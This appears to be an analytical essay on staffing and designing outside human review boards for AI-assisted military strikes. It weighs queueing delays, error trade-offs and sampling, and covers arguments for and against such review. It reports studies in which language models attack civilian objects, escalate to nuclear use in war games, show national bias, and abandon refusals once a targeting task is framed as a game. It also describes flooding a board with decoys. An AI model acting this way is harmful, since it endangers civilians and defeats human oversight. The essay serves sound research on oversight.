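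Thirteen judges working 80 days a year provide 1,040 working days. Assuming six hours of reading time a day, they have about 52 minutes for each application. The true figure is lower because the judges also help with inspections. They work from a written file and ask whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, without redoing the investigation. Even with this limited form of review, the 1,000 targets of the first day of the Iran war would have taken them about seven weeks on this schedule.

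An agency that cannot wait may act before a judge approves the warrant. The person who issues the urgent warrant must tell a judge, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse it. In 2024, 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants and 565 of the 3,028 warrants for hacking devices were urgent, about 14% of the two kinds together.

If the judge refuses to approve an urgent warrant, it lapses, but under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* anything the agency has already done under it remains lawful. The judge can order the agency to destroy the recordings, which undoes much of the harm. A board that refused a strike three days after it happened could not undo any of the harm. Copying the British rule would therefore turn prior review into after-the-fact review for every case that the armed force called urgent.

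The same office also handles a much larger number of simpler cases, in which police and other bodies apply for communications data, such as who called whom and when, usually without the content. IPCO's staff decided about 320,500 of these applications in 2024, or nearly 880 a day. They approved 91%, sent 9% back for more work and rejected 65. People can therefore review this many decisions a day if the questions are narrow and most applicants can wait. IPCO aims to answer the most urgent applications it receives within six working hours, the middle group by the end of the next working day, and the rest by the end of the sixth working day. Police approve the truly urgent ones themselves, without sending them to IPCO's staff.

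### How many reviewers a board would need

The number of reviewers on duty follows from a simple formula:

reviewers needed = decisions a day × panel size × hours for each decision ÷ (working hours × share of time usable)

Suppose a board must review 1,000 decisions a day in panels of three, and each panel takes two hours per decision. Reviewers work six hours a day and spend 80% of that time on cases. The board then needs 1,000 × 3 × 2 ÷ (6 × 0.8) = 1,250 reviewers. If each decision takes ten minutes, it needs about 105. All the inputs except the 1,000 decisions are illustrative. The table applies the formula to other review times, including those from Britain and Gaza.

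| Time for each decision | Reviewers needed in panels of three | Reviewers needed if each works alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1,250 | 417 |
| 50 minutes (about the British maximum) | 521 | 174 |
| 10 minutes | 105 | 35 |
| 20 seconds (as reported in Gaza) | 4 | 2 |

These figures count the people needed on a given day. If each person works 220 days a year and the board operates every day, it has to employ about 2,070 people to have 1,250 on duty. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had about 200 people at its height. A staff of that size, working in panels of three for two hours a case, could review 160 decisions a day.

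The Conversation cites a +972 report that another Israeli program, Habsora, which looks for buildings to bomb, generates targets "almost automatically". A small board that spent two hours on each case could not keep up with such a program. Fifteen people, as many as the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission has, could review 12 cases a day. Working every day, they would need more than eight years to review 37,000 names. But the table also shows that feasibility depends mostly on how long a proper check takes. A government that can afford thousands of strikes can afford 105 reviewers. Ten minutes might be enough to compare two dated satellite images of a building, but it is unlikely to be enough to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group.

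Assigning one reviewer to each case instead of three would free two-thirds of the staff or allow three times as long per case. This would be worthwhile if most errors do not show in the case file, because a reviewer with six hours instead of two would have time to phone people in the town concerned. If the main danger is a government pressuring a lone reviewer, it would be better to keep three.

### Why a board with enough staff still has a queue

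The formula assumes that cases arrive evenly and take equally long. In practice some hours bring several cases and others none, so a queue forms even when the board has enough capacity on average. The simplest mathematical model has one panel, random arrivals and review times that vary widely around an average. In that model,

average time from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

with capacity and arrivals counted in cases a day. Suppose a panel sits around the clock and takes two hours over an average case, so it can finish 12 a day. With the illustrative figures above, keeping three people at work all day and night already takes all 15 members.

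| Cases arriving each day | Share of the panel's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 4 hours |
| 9 | 75% | 8 hours |
| 11 | 92% | 24 hours |
| 11.5 | 96% | 48 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

An increase from 6 cases a day to 11 makes the delay six times as long, even though the work slightly less than doubles. A board that seemed to have plenty of staff in a quiet month could therefore be days behind soon after fighting intensified.

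In the same model, a faster panel that averages ten minutes a case and is busy only half the time would take an average of 20 minutes to reach a decision, including time in the queue. It would still miss a 20-minute deadline in about 37% of cases.

Delay can also work like a veto. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher may drive off at any moment and stays in one place for four hours on average. If the board takes an average of four hours, it will finish before the launcher leaves about half the time. If it takes an average of 24 hours, it will finish in time only about once in seven cases, so it could approve every strike and still prevent most of them. Delay matters much less for strikes on fixed sites such as depots, so a board could sensibly start with those, at least until it knew how long its queue was.

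If a second panel of the same speed shared the 11 cases a day, the average time to a decision would fall from 24 hours to about two and a half. Each panel would then be idle for more than half of its time, which a finance ministry might regard as waste. Reviewing urgent cases first costs less, but it delays all the others, and in war most cases may be urgent. No level of staffing would make review fast enough for missile interception, where crews have seconds or a few minutes.

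### Errors stopped and sound decisions blocked

A board that reviews every decision will also misjudge many of them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that reviewers stop 60% of the wrong decisions but also veto 5% of the sound ones. They stop 12 errors, let 8 through, and block 49 sound decisions. About four-fifths of their vetoes are mistakes because sound decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, even though the reviewers judge the great majority of cases correctly.

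The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the rates are illustrative, though the 10% error rate matches what the officers said about Lavender.

| Assumption | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Sound decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| 10% of decisions are wrong | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.5% of decisions are wrong | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Reviewers stop only 30% of errors | 6 | 14 | 49 |
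| Reviewers veto only 1% of sound decisions | 12 | 8 | 10 |

In the first row, reviewers block about four sound decisions for every error they stop. The review is worthwhile only if stopping a wrong attack matters more than four times as much as allowing a sound one. That is clearly true if the error would have hit a full school and the sound attacks were on empty warehouses that the force can bomb next week. It might not be true if the blocked attacks were on launchers about to fire at a city. At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewers block about 17 sound decisions for every error they stop, so the better the armed force's own checks, the weaker the case for having a board review everything. At 10%, the board blocks more errors than sound decisions.

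These figures overstate the board's value because they leave out sound attacks that lapse while the file waits for review. They also understate it because they treat every veto as final, when a board could send a file back with a question. IPCO's staff return about 450 communications-data applications for each one they reject. If the armed force answers within a day, a wrongful objection delays an attack on a building by one day, but it probably prevents an attack on a moving target.

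### What a random sample can show

A board that cannot check everything could still find out how often a program is wrong. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the board checks 300 chosen at random, the probability that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 60% of errors, the probability of finding at least one falls to about 84%, and they need about 500 cases to restore it to 95%. Finding no errors in 300 cases is reassuring only to the extent that reviewers can recognise errors, so a board should test them on planted errors before relying on the result.

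Fifteen reviewers working in panels of three, at two hours a case, could review a sample of 300 names in 25 working days. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the size of the sample, not the size of the list, so 300 names would be about as informative for a list of 37,000 as for one of 5,000. If Lavender's true error rate was 10%, a sample of that size would usually give an estimate between about 7% and 13%. The 90% accuracy figure reportedly came from a sample that the army had checked before approving wide use of the list. The army could use such a sample to estimate how many names were wrong, but commanders still had to decide whether an error rate of one in ten was acceptable.

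Checking a sample of 300 out of 37,000 names covers fewer than 1% of them. The sample protects the other people only if somebody can suspend or correct the program when the results are bad, and only if the results arrive while the program is still in use. Results that arrive 25 working days after the start of a short war may be too late.

A board could use part of its time for the riskiest cases. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 100 of the 1,000 decisions rest on old records and contain 10 of the 20 errors. With the same rates as before, reviewing only those 100 would take 125 reviewers instead of 1,250. It would stop 6 errors, half as many as full review, and wrongly block 4 or 5 sound decisions, less than a tenth as many. The board would still need to review a random sample of the other 900 to find out whether it had misjudged which decisions were riskiest.

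Complaints are another way to find cases worth checking. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) reviews how police forces in England and Wales handled a complaint when the complainant is dissatisfied. It completed 3,273 such reviews in 2025/26 and found fault in 27% of them, while the judges refused less than 0.2%. The decisions are too different for a close comparison, but it makes sense that reviewers find fault more often when someone has chosen to challenge a decision than in a routine check. A complaint about a strike can only come afterwards, from survivors or relatives who can reach the board.

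Some faults do not appear in any single application. In 2023 IPCO asked the intelligence agencies MI5 and GCHQ to account for USB sticks, laptops and other portable devices that might hold intercepted data, and neither could find them all. Cybernews' *The UK's spy agency struggles to locate thousands of USB sticks* reports that GCHQ now estimates it cannot immediately locate thousands. Judges would not have found this problem by reading warrant applications. A military board would likewise need some inspectors to check how a program is used, as well as reviewers to read files.

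A sample is also useless if the armed force withholds the files the board picked. When IPCO's inspectors asked the Foreign Office for documents after an inspection in November 2023, officials refused, and in July 2024 so did the Foreign Secretary, who thought the papers were outside IPCO's remit. No public authority had refused the commissioner a document before. The next Foreign Secretary released them in September, after the commissioner formally requested them under his legal power to compel disclosure. This took ten months, even though the country was at peace and both bodies were part of the same state.

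The American armed forces could begin sampling decisions for review without a foreign board. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how thoroughly the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, Military Times reports. He wanted reviews after operations to establish whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that it is hard to reconstruct how some AI systems produced a recommendation. Reviewers could still check whether a building was a barracks, but they might not learn why the software classified it as one, which makes it harder to prevent similar mistakes.

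### When the work arrives all at once

The number of cases sent to a board would vary in wartime. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli army until 2023, said that its target-producing unit generated 100 targets a day once it began using AI in 2021. He said the earlier rate in Gaza was about 50 a year, so a board staffed for that rate would have received about two years' work each day.

American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, half of them on the first day. A board of 250 reviewers, working in panels of three at two hours a case, could review 200 decisions a day. It would have had about 800 cases waiting at the end of the first day and 1,200 at the end of the fourth. About 42 reviewers could have reviewed the first 1,000 targets before the war began if they had started a month earlier, but the United States would have had to show its target list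 to outsiders that far ahead of a surprise attack.

When the pandemic threatened to keep Britain's surveillance judges from working in 2020, IPCO appointed ten temporary judges. The *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020* also moved the deadline for reviewing an urgent warrant from the third working day to the ninth. Both measures were sensible for surveillance. A military board could also appoint temporary reviewers if it kept a reserve list. But extending its deadlines would mean either holding strikes for longer or letting more of them go ahead unreviewed.

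The ten temporary judges were available because Britain has plenty of retired senior judges. Few people outside the armed forces know how to read a targeting file, and even fewer also know the district, speak its language and have clearance to see secret intelligence. New staff on IPCO's authorisations team take a six-week induction course, and the busiest part of a war may be over before a course that long ends.

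A shortage of one skill can limit how many cases the whole board reviews. Suppose every case needs an hour each from a lawyer, an image analyst and a local expert. With 40 lawyers, 20 analysts and 3 local experts, each with 4.8 usable hours a day, the lawyers could cover 192 cases a day, the analysts 96 and the local experts 14. The board could then complete only 14 reviews a day, and recruiting more lawyers would not raise that number. These figures are invented, but local experts would probably be the scarcest group on most real boards, because regional knowledge does not transfer from one war to the next.

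IPCO's technologists advise the judges rather than review individual cases, which saves their limited time. Half a dozen specialists sit on a panel that helps the judges understand new technology and joins some inspections. A board could similarly ask local experts to prepare maps and guidance in advance, and telephone them only about doubtful cases. Its other members would then have to recognise which cases are doubtful.

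### Flooding the board

An enemy could deliberately overload the board with decoys, since a plywood launcher costs very little to build and takes six hours of expert time to examine. When 10 cases a day reach the panel that can finish 12, the average decision takes 12 hours. If the enemy sets out one convincing decoy launcher a day and the targeting software recommends striking it, the average doubles to 24 hours. With two decoys a day, the backlog never stops growing.

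False claims that a site is protected would have a similar effect if the board accepted submissions from the public. Police complaints in England and Wales rose 15% to a record 108,897 in 2025/26, which the Independent Office for Police Conduct attributes partly to AI tools that make complaining easier and partly to better recording by the police. Nothing suggests that anyone was trying to overload the complaints system, but a hostile government could overload the board by generating thousands of plausible reports that particular buildings are clinics. Some of those reports would be true, so the board could not discard them without checking.

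The armed force under review could cause the same problem without meaning to. Police applicants in Britain set the urgency of their own requests for communications data. The share of requests in the most urgent grade that IPCO handles more than doubled after 2019 and reached 25% in April 2024, which delayed routine cases. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, and IPCO's work with them helped bring the share down to 18% by November. Those applicants only wanted faster answers, and commanders in a war would have a much stronger reason to call everything urgent.

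When a board receives more proposed strikes than it can review in time, the enemy benefits if undecided strikes lapse, and the armed force benefits if they go ahead. One remedy is to give the force a fixed number of urgent reviews each day and let it choose which cases get them. The board could also let undecided strikes on moving targets go ahead while those on fixed sites wait, so that neither side gets the full benefit of overloading it.

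A force could also reduce the number of cases by making each one larger. Instead of submitting 100 buildings separately, it might submit them as one "logistics network". Canada's Intelligence Commissioner must approve certain intelligence activities before they begin. The Commissioner received only 14 authorisations in 2025 and approved 13 in full and one in part, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026). One person can handle this work because an authorisation can cover a whole class of activities. In the partly approved case, the minister had not explained how some acts in a proposed new class would comply with the law. Grouping works if the members of a group are alike, but it would have hidden the Minab school among the buildings of a naval base. A board would need a rule that each building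 counts as a separate decision, or at least the right to split a group.

A government can also overload a reviewer by limiting its budget. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants that the British judges review, also allocates IPCO's money. For 2025/26 the office received £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, while applications for communications data had been growing by about 10% a year. IPCO said further cuts would probably slow its answers on communications data or make its inspections fewer and shallower. A regional board funded by several governments would depend less on any one of them, but a member state at war could still stop paying its share just as the board's caseload began to grow.

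## The arguments for and against outside human review

Whether so many reviewers would be worthwhile depends on whether outside review does more good than harm. Most writers on military AI instead discuss whether a person must judge an attack at all. A commander who studies each target carefully provides human judgement without a board, so arguments for human judgement do not by themselves justify outside review of strikes.

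Each of the four main arguments for outside review combines factual claims with a moral claim, and evidence could in principle settle only the factual ones.

| Argument for review | Factual premises | Moral premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable errors | Targeting software makes errors, and people can recognise many of them | An attacker must take reasonable care not to kill by mistake | A person should check before an attack |
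| Less stake in the attack | People who planned an attack have reasons to approve it, and outsiders have fewer | Those who gain from an attack should not be the only judges of it | Outsiders should do the checking |
| Law and dignity | The laws of war call for judgements about particular cases, which software cannot make | Nobody should die by a machine's decision alone | A person should judge each attack |
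| Escalation | AI advice leans towards escalation, and a pause lets people choose a milder step | Avoiding a wider war justifies some military cost | Grave steps should wait for human review |

Only the argument about stake concludes that the reviewers must be outsiders.

### Errors that a person would notice

Language models can choose targets that the law forbids. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and all three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm late in a crisis than early on. Versions adapted for military use might behave differently from the off-the-shelf models tested.

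Newer models still have the problem. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), researchers asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Those that refused complied when led to think the task was a game. In one test, Kimi K3.1 Pro noted people lying on the ground in an image of the aftermath and still reported them as another detection, which few human observers would have done.

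Michael Santoro, a professor of management, doubts that people would do better than AI in a real fight. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They look at how it moves and whether that fits local habits. He argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He also sees no reason why a tired operator would cope better with a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data.

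Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks telling these apart takes judgement that more data will not supply. He would accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open sea, but not in close ground combat.

Ramos's own experience partly supports Santoro, though. Twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. Ramos authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

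Santoro's objection is much weaker when reviewers can consult sources the software lacks, such as the website of the school in Minab. Such reviewers could be outsiders or the commander's own staff.

### Outsiders' smaller stake in the attack

Outside reviewers have less reason than planners to approve a doubtful strike, because planners want their operation to succeed and may have a superior who is in a hurry. British surveillance warrants require a judge's approval for the same reason. But neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch relies on this argument or recommends outside approval of individual strikes. Human Rights Watch recommends meaningful human control, transparency and common practices for auditing military AI, and the ICRC wants treaty rules for weapons.

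One objection to outside review is that outsiders have interests of their own, as the UN officials who withheld air support at Srebrenica did. Outsiders also suffer less from a wrong refusal. A reviewer in Oman is not in danger from a rocket launcher that survives because a strike was refused. This is a reason to limit outsiders to questions of fact, such as whether a building is a school, and let the commander judge the military advantage.

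Outside reviewers might also notice national bias in the software. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) tested whether models would destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians when the strike would also kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Iranian. This was one commentator's informal test, and the pattern did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5. Still, an Iranian or Turkish reviewer would have more reason than an American to look for such a bias.

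### What law and dignity require

Human Rights Watch argues that the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution all require judgment by a person with the necessary training, information, time and procedures. Software produces statistical inferences instead, and users often cannot tell when these are unreliable, because the system is too complex or the supplier keeps its workings secret. Testing only partly shows how AI will behave, and attackers cannot limit a weapon's effects if they cannot anticipate them. Human Rights Watch therefore wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states guarantee human control at a speed and scale that users can manage.

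The ICRC's case in *Autonomous weapons* (2021) concerns weapons that attack by themselves, without the user choosing the specific target or the precise time and place. Maurer, then the ICRC's president, imagined in his speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* a weapon that mistook civilian buses for troop transports and attacked every bus over a wide area.

Whether existing law requires a person to judge each attack is open to interpretation. Russia and the United States oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, and the Pentagon's directive lets a commander exercise judgement when releasing a weapon. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, the ICRC's weapons expert Laurent Gisel makes the good point that a soldier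 may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon. A judgement made beforehand cannot take account of that. The dispute remains open after more than 120 states met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to agree on a framework for the next two years, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

The argument from dignity is purely moral, so it would hold even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Gisel says that weapons aimed at people reduce them to data. Supporters of the weapons answer that machines will be more precise and will not kill out of fear or vengeance, according to Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars*. The dignity argument also has a weakness, because a civilian shot by a frightened soldier hardly dies with more dignity than one killed by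 a machine.

The ICRC's position partly answers this objection because it is narrow. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. Gisel considers the risks of missile defence on warships relatively limited. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeats the call for a ban on weapons that target people. Many people share the moral view behind it. Reuters reported in 2019 that six in ten of 18,795 people polled in 26 countries opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons. Governments have to take that view into account, even though its popularity does not make it right.

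The legal duties fall on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and a commander's careful judgement would also satisfy the demand for dignity, so neither argument shows that a regional board is needed. Outsiders could check whether the commander had the time and information to judge carefully, but they could do so after the attack.

### Whether a pause would prevent escalation

Maurer warned in 2021 that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict if nobody had the time or means to switch them off. Most experiments on escalation have instead tested AI as a decision-maker or adviser. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

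*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment, which used models that are now obsolete. Eight copies of one language model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 kinds of action, scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs for each starting scenario. Even when no country had attacked another at the start, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model significantly de-escalated. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

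In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the models chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

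To imitate accidents, the game also replaced some choices at random with more aggressive ones. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and criticizes Payne's totals for including them. Accidents caused both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war. But they affected only about 7% of roughly 660 choices, so they probably do not account for most of the tactical nuclear use.

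*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

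Part of the gap between 2% and 95% is arithmetic, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a nuclear choice has probability p each time and a game contains n choices, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Payne's games averaged about 31 choices across both players. If each choice had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. This assumes the choices were independent, but they were not, because one side's attack often provoked the other. The rest of the gap may come from the scenarios or from the pressure of playing against an opponent.

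Neither study shows that the models are more aggressive than people, because neither had people play the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own war game with AI players, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of the escalation is still unknown.

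Better instructions might reduce the problem without any reviewers. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model in one scenario and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. Someone would also need to check the instructions, which can change during a crisis.

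No study has tested whether a pause for human review would reduce escalation. Officers did use a few minutes well in the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, but they had separate sensor data to consult. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest a simpler check, which is to ask the model the same question several times. When they put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff officer who repeated the question would therefore often see the advice change. Jensen and colleagues also report that some models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

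Reviewers from other countries in the region might add caution because a wider war could reach their own countries. But they might also want a rival weakened, so the risk of escalation supports a pause more clearly than a regional board.

### What delay costs

The arguments against review also mix fact and morality.

| Argument against review | Factual premises | Moral premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
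| Delay | Some attacks save lives, and review delays them | Deaths that an attack would have prevented count against review | Urgent attacks should not wait |
| Impatient opponent | The enemy will not wait, and speed brings victory | A state need not accept a rule that helps an enemy who ignores it | No state should accept review alone |
| Accuracy | A reviewer may judge less accurately than the machine | The number of mistakes matters more than who decides | The more accurate judge should decide |
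| Responsibility | Shared approval makes it unclear who decided | Someone must answer for each attack | The commander alone should decide |
| Timing | Earlier automated choices leave little to decide at the end | Human choices should govern the use of force | People should set the software's priorities beforehand |

Delay does the most harm when the target is about to kill someone. Suppose, using invented figures, that software proposes 100 strikes on rocket launchers, and two are mistakes that would each kill ten civilians. Reviewers who stop 60% of the errors save 12 lives on average. But if ten launchers fire during the review and each salvo kills two people, the delay leads to 20 deaths, so a careful board could cause more deaths than it prevents. If the targets were supply depots, the same board would save the 12 lives and the delay would do little harm.

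The comparison also depends on how one weighs the deaths, which evidence about delay cannot settle. Many people think it worse to kill a bystander by mistake than to fail to stop an enemy from killing someone. With the figures above, a government would still choose review if it gave deaths from its own mistakes more than about 1.7 times the weight of deaths it failed to prevent. But a government also has a special duty to protect its own people, which would be a reason to give more weight to the deaths it fails to prevent.

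### An opponent who does not wait

A state that must submit its attacks to a board acts more slowly, which gives more time to an enemy that has accepted no such rule. American military doctrine draws heavily on the strategist John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Drinkall notes that doctrine based on this idea ties success to completing the cycle faster and more accurately than the enemy.

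Payne's games offer some support for the argument that restraint is dangerous when only one side practises it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and kept to it. It lost all four of those games against other models, despite having nuclear superiority, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and posturing.

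The evidence is indirect because it comes from language models rather than states, and it shows a short delay rather than general restraint. If the pattern holds, it favours a rule that binds both rivals, such as India and Pakistan. Each would then need proof that the other was also submitting its attacks for review, which would be hard to get during a war. The objection to acting alone is also weaker for fixed targets.

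### A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine

In several experiments, people who overruled a machine did worse than the machine would have done alone. A board of tired reviewers working from the same information could also do worse than the machine.

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to carrying out a mistaken strike and blocking a sound one. Suppose software is right about 95 of 100 proposed strikes, and a reviewer correctly judges 80% of the sound strikes and 80% of the mistaken ones. The reviewer stops four of the five mistaken strikes but also blocks 19 sound ones. Wrong decisions rise from 5 to 20, while wrongful attacks fall from 5 to 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm comes from blocking the 19 sound strikes.

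Santoro argues that an army should settle this trade-off between missed threats and wrong targets in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators under pressure will each weigh the two differently. This is a sound objection to letting a board's duty members apply their own standards. It matters less if they follow a published standard and only look for facts that the software lacks.

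### Who answers for an attack

Ramos immediately told his commander that the order to fire had been his decision and his responsibility. A machine cannot take responsibility in this way. The term "responsibility gap" describes cases in which people and AI share a decision and nobody clearly answers for it. Drinkall traces the term to a 2004 paper by Matthias. Yves Daccord, then the ICRC's director-general, told Reuters in 2019 that people can be held accountable for attacks by remotely operated drones, but that autonomous weapons were "new territory".

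The difficulty of assigning blame is usually an argument for human judgement, but it also counts against a board. After a mistaken strike, the commander could say that the board had cleared it, and the members could say that they had relied on the commander's file. It might be equally hard to assign blame for a wrongly blocked strike, as in Bosnia.

Santoro thinks existing military justice can handle shared responsibility. It already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more culpable than one who followed proper procedures. By the same logic, a board member would be negligent for voting without opening the file, but not for missing a forged document after reading the file carefully.

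The law could state that a board's approval is no defence for a commander who had reason to doubt the target. Commanders already take legal advice without giving up responsibility for their attacks. This rule would keep commanders answerable unless their governments declined to prosecute.

### Human judgement at the design stage

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University call relying on a person's approval of each strike "as obvious as it is wrong". In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving that person few options, perhaps only yes or no. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

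They would instead build the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into the software. Their model treats its behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components. The slow ones carry lasting aims and policy limits, and the fast ones react to local events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens the behaviour A(f) at each frequency f, which gives the governed behaviour S(f). In its simplest form:

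S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

For example, a commander might choose low weights for rapid changes of target near a town, so that the software keeps to its original task. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to turn a rule such as proportionality into weights, and they report no tests of the model.

Santoro reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. He argues that if the balance between missed threats and wrong targets is a matter of policy, the people who design and authorise a system make the most important decision. He would still want people to watch during operations for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in the pattern of attacks, but not to second-guess single decisions under fire. He considers this consistent with the Pentagon's directive, which does not say when people must exercise their judgement.

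The best objection is that some facts arise only after engineers have designed the software. A family may move into a building on the morning of a strike, or a soldier may surrender. Human Rights Watch's point about testing also applies, since designers cannot set sensible limits for behaviour they cannot predict. Santoro's monitors could notice a series of errors, but possibly only after several strikes.

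Supporters of early control could reply that good design includes rules for such cases. A designer could make a weapon stop when it loses contact with its operator, or block attacks on buildings whose records are outdated. The second rule might have saved the school in Minab if commanders could not waive it.

Most of Santoro, Annett and Giordano's objections to late approval do not apply to outsiders who review a system before a war, though the three do not propose such reviewers. Outside reviewers could ask how many missed threats the army is willing to accept to avoid one wrongful attack, and test whether the software keeps to that ratio. The army would have a strong reason to keep the ratio secret, because an enemy who knew it could make launchers look just civilian enough to escape attack.

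## Design options compared

The objections about delay and secrecy are strongest against a board that rules on single strikes while commanders wait. A board could instead judge a system before a war, approve a class of decisions in advance, check a sample of decisions within days, or investigate the worst incidents. The table compares these four designs with prior review of single strikes. Its deadlines and thresholds are suggestions, chosen to make the designs specific enough to compare.

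| Design | What triggers review | Deadline | Board's power | Evidence needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System approval | New weapon, software or rules of use, or a change beyond approved limits | Several months, before troops receive it | Approve, refuse or attach conditions | Test results, rules of use, a working copy to test | Wartime use differs from the tests |
| Class approval | A request to let a weapon make one kind of decision in a stated area | One to two weeks, before the operation | Approve with limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks | Target description, maps, data on where civilians move | An unusual case falls inside an approved class |
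| Prior review | A decision that could start or widen a war, or a strike on a fixed site with an old record | 48 hours, or afterwards in an emergency | Suspend the decision | The full file and outside sources | Commanders call ordinary cases emergencies |
| Sampled review | A random draw from all decisions, plus extra draws from risky ones | Five days after the decision | Publish error rates and suspend the software | Logs, images and the result of each attack | Results come too late for people already hit |
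| Incident investigation | Ten or more civilian deaths, or an attack on a school or hospital | First findings in 30 days, full report in six months | Publish findings, recommend compensation or prosecution | Logs, witnesses and access to the site | The attacker withholds evidence or ignores the findings |

System approval gives a board the least work, because new weapons come up for review far less often than targets do. The board learns how a system usually behaves, but not the facts of any particular attack.

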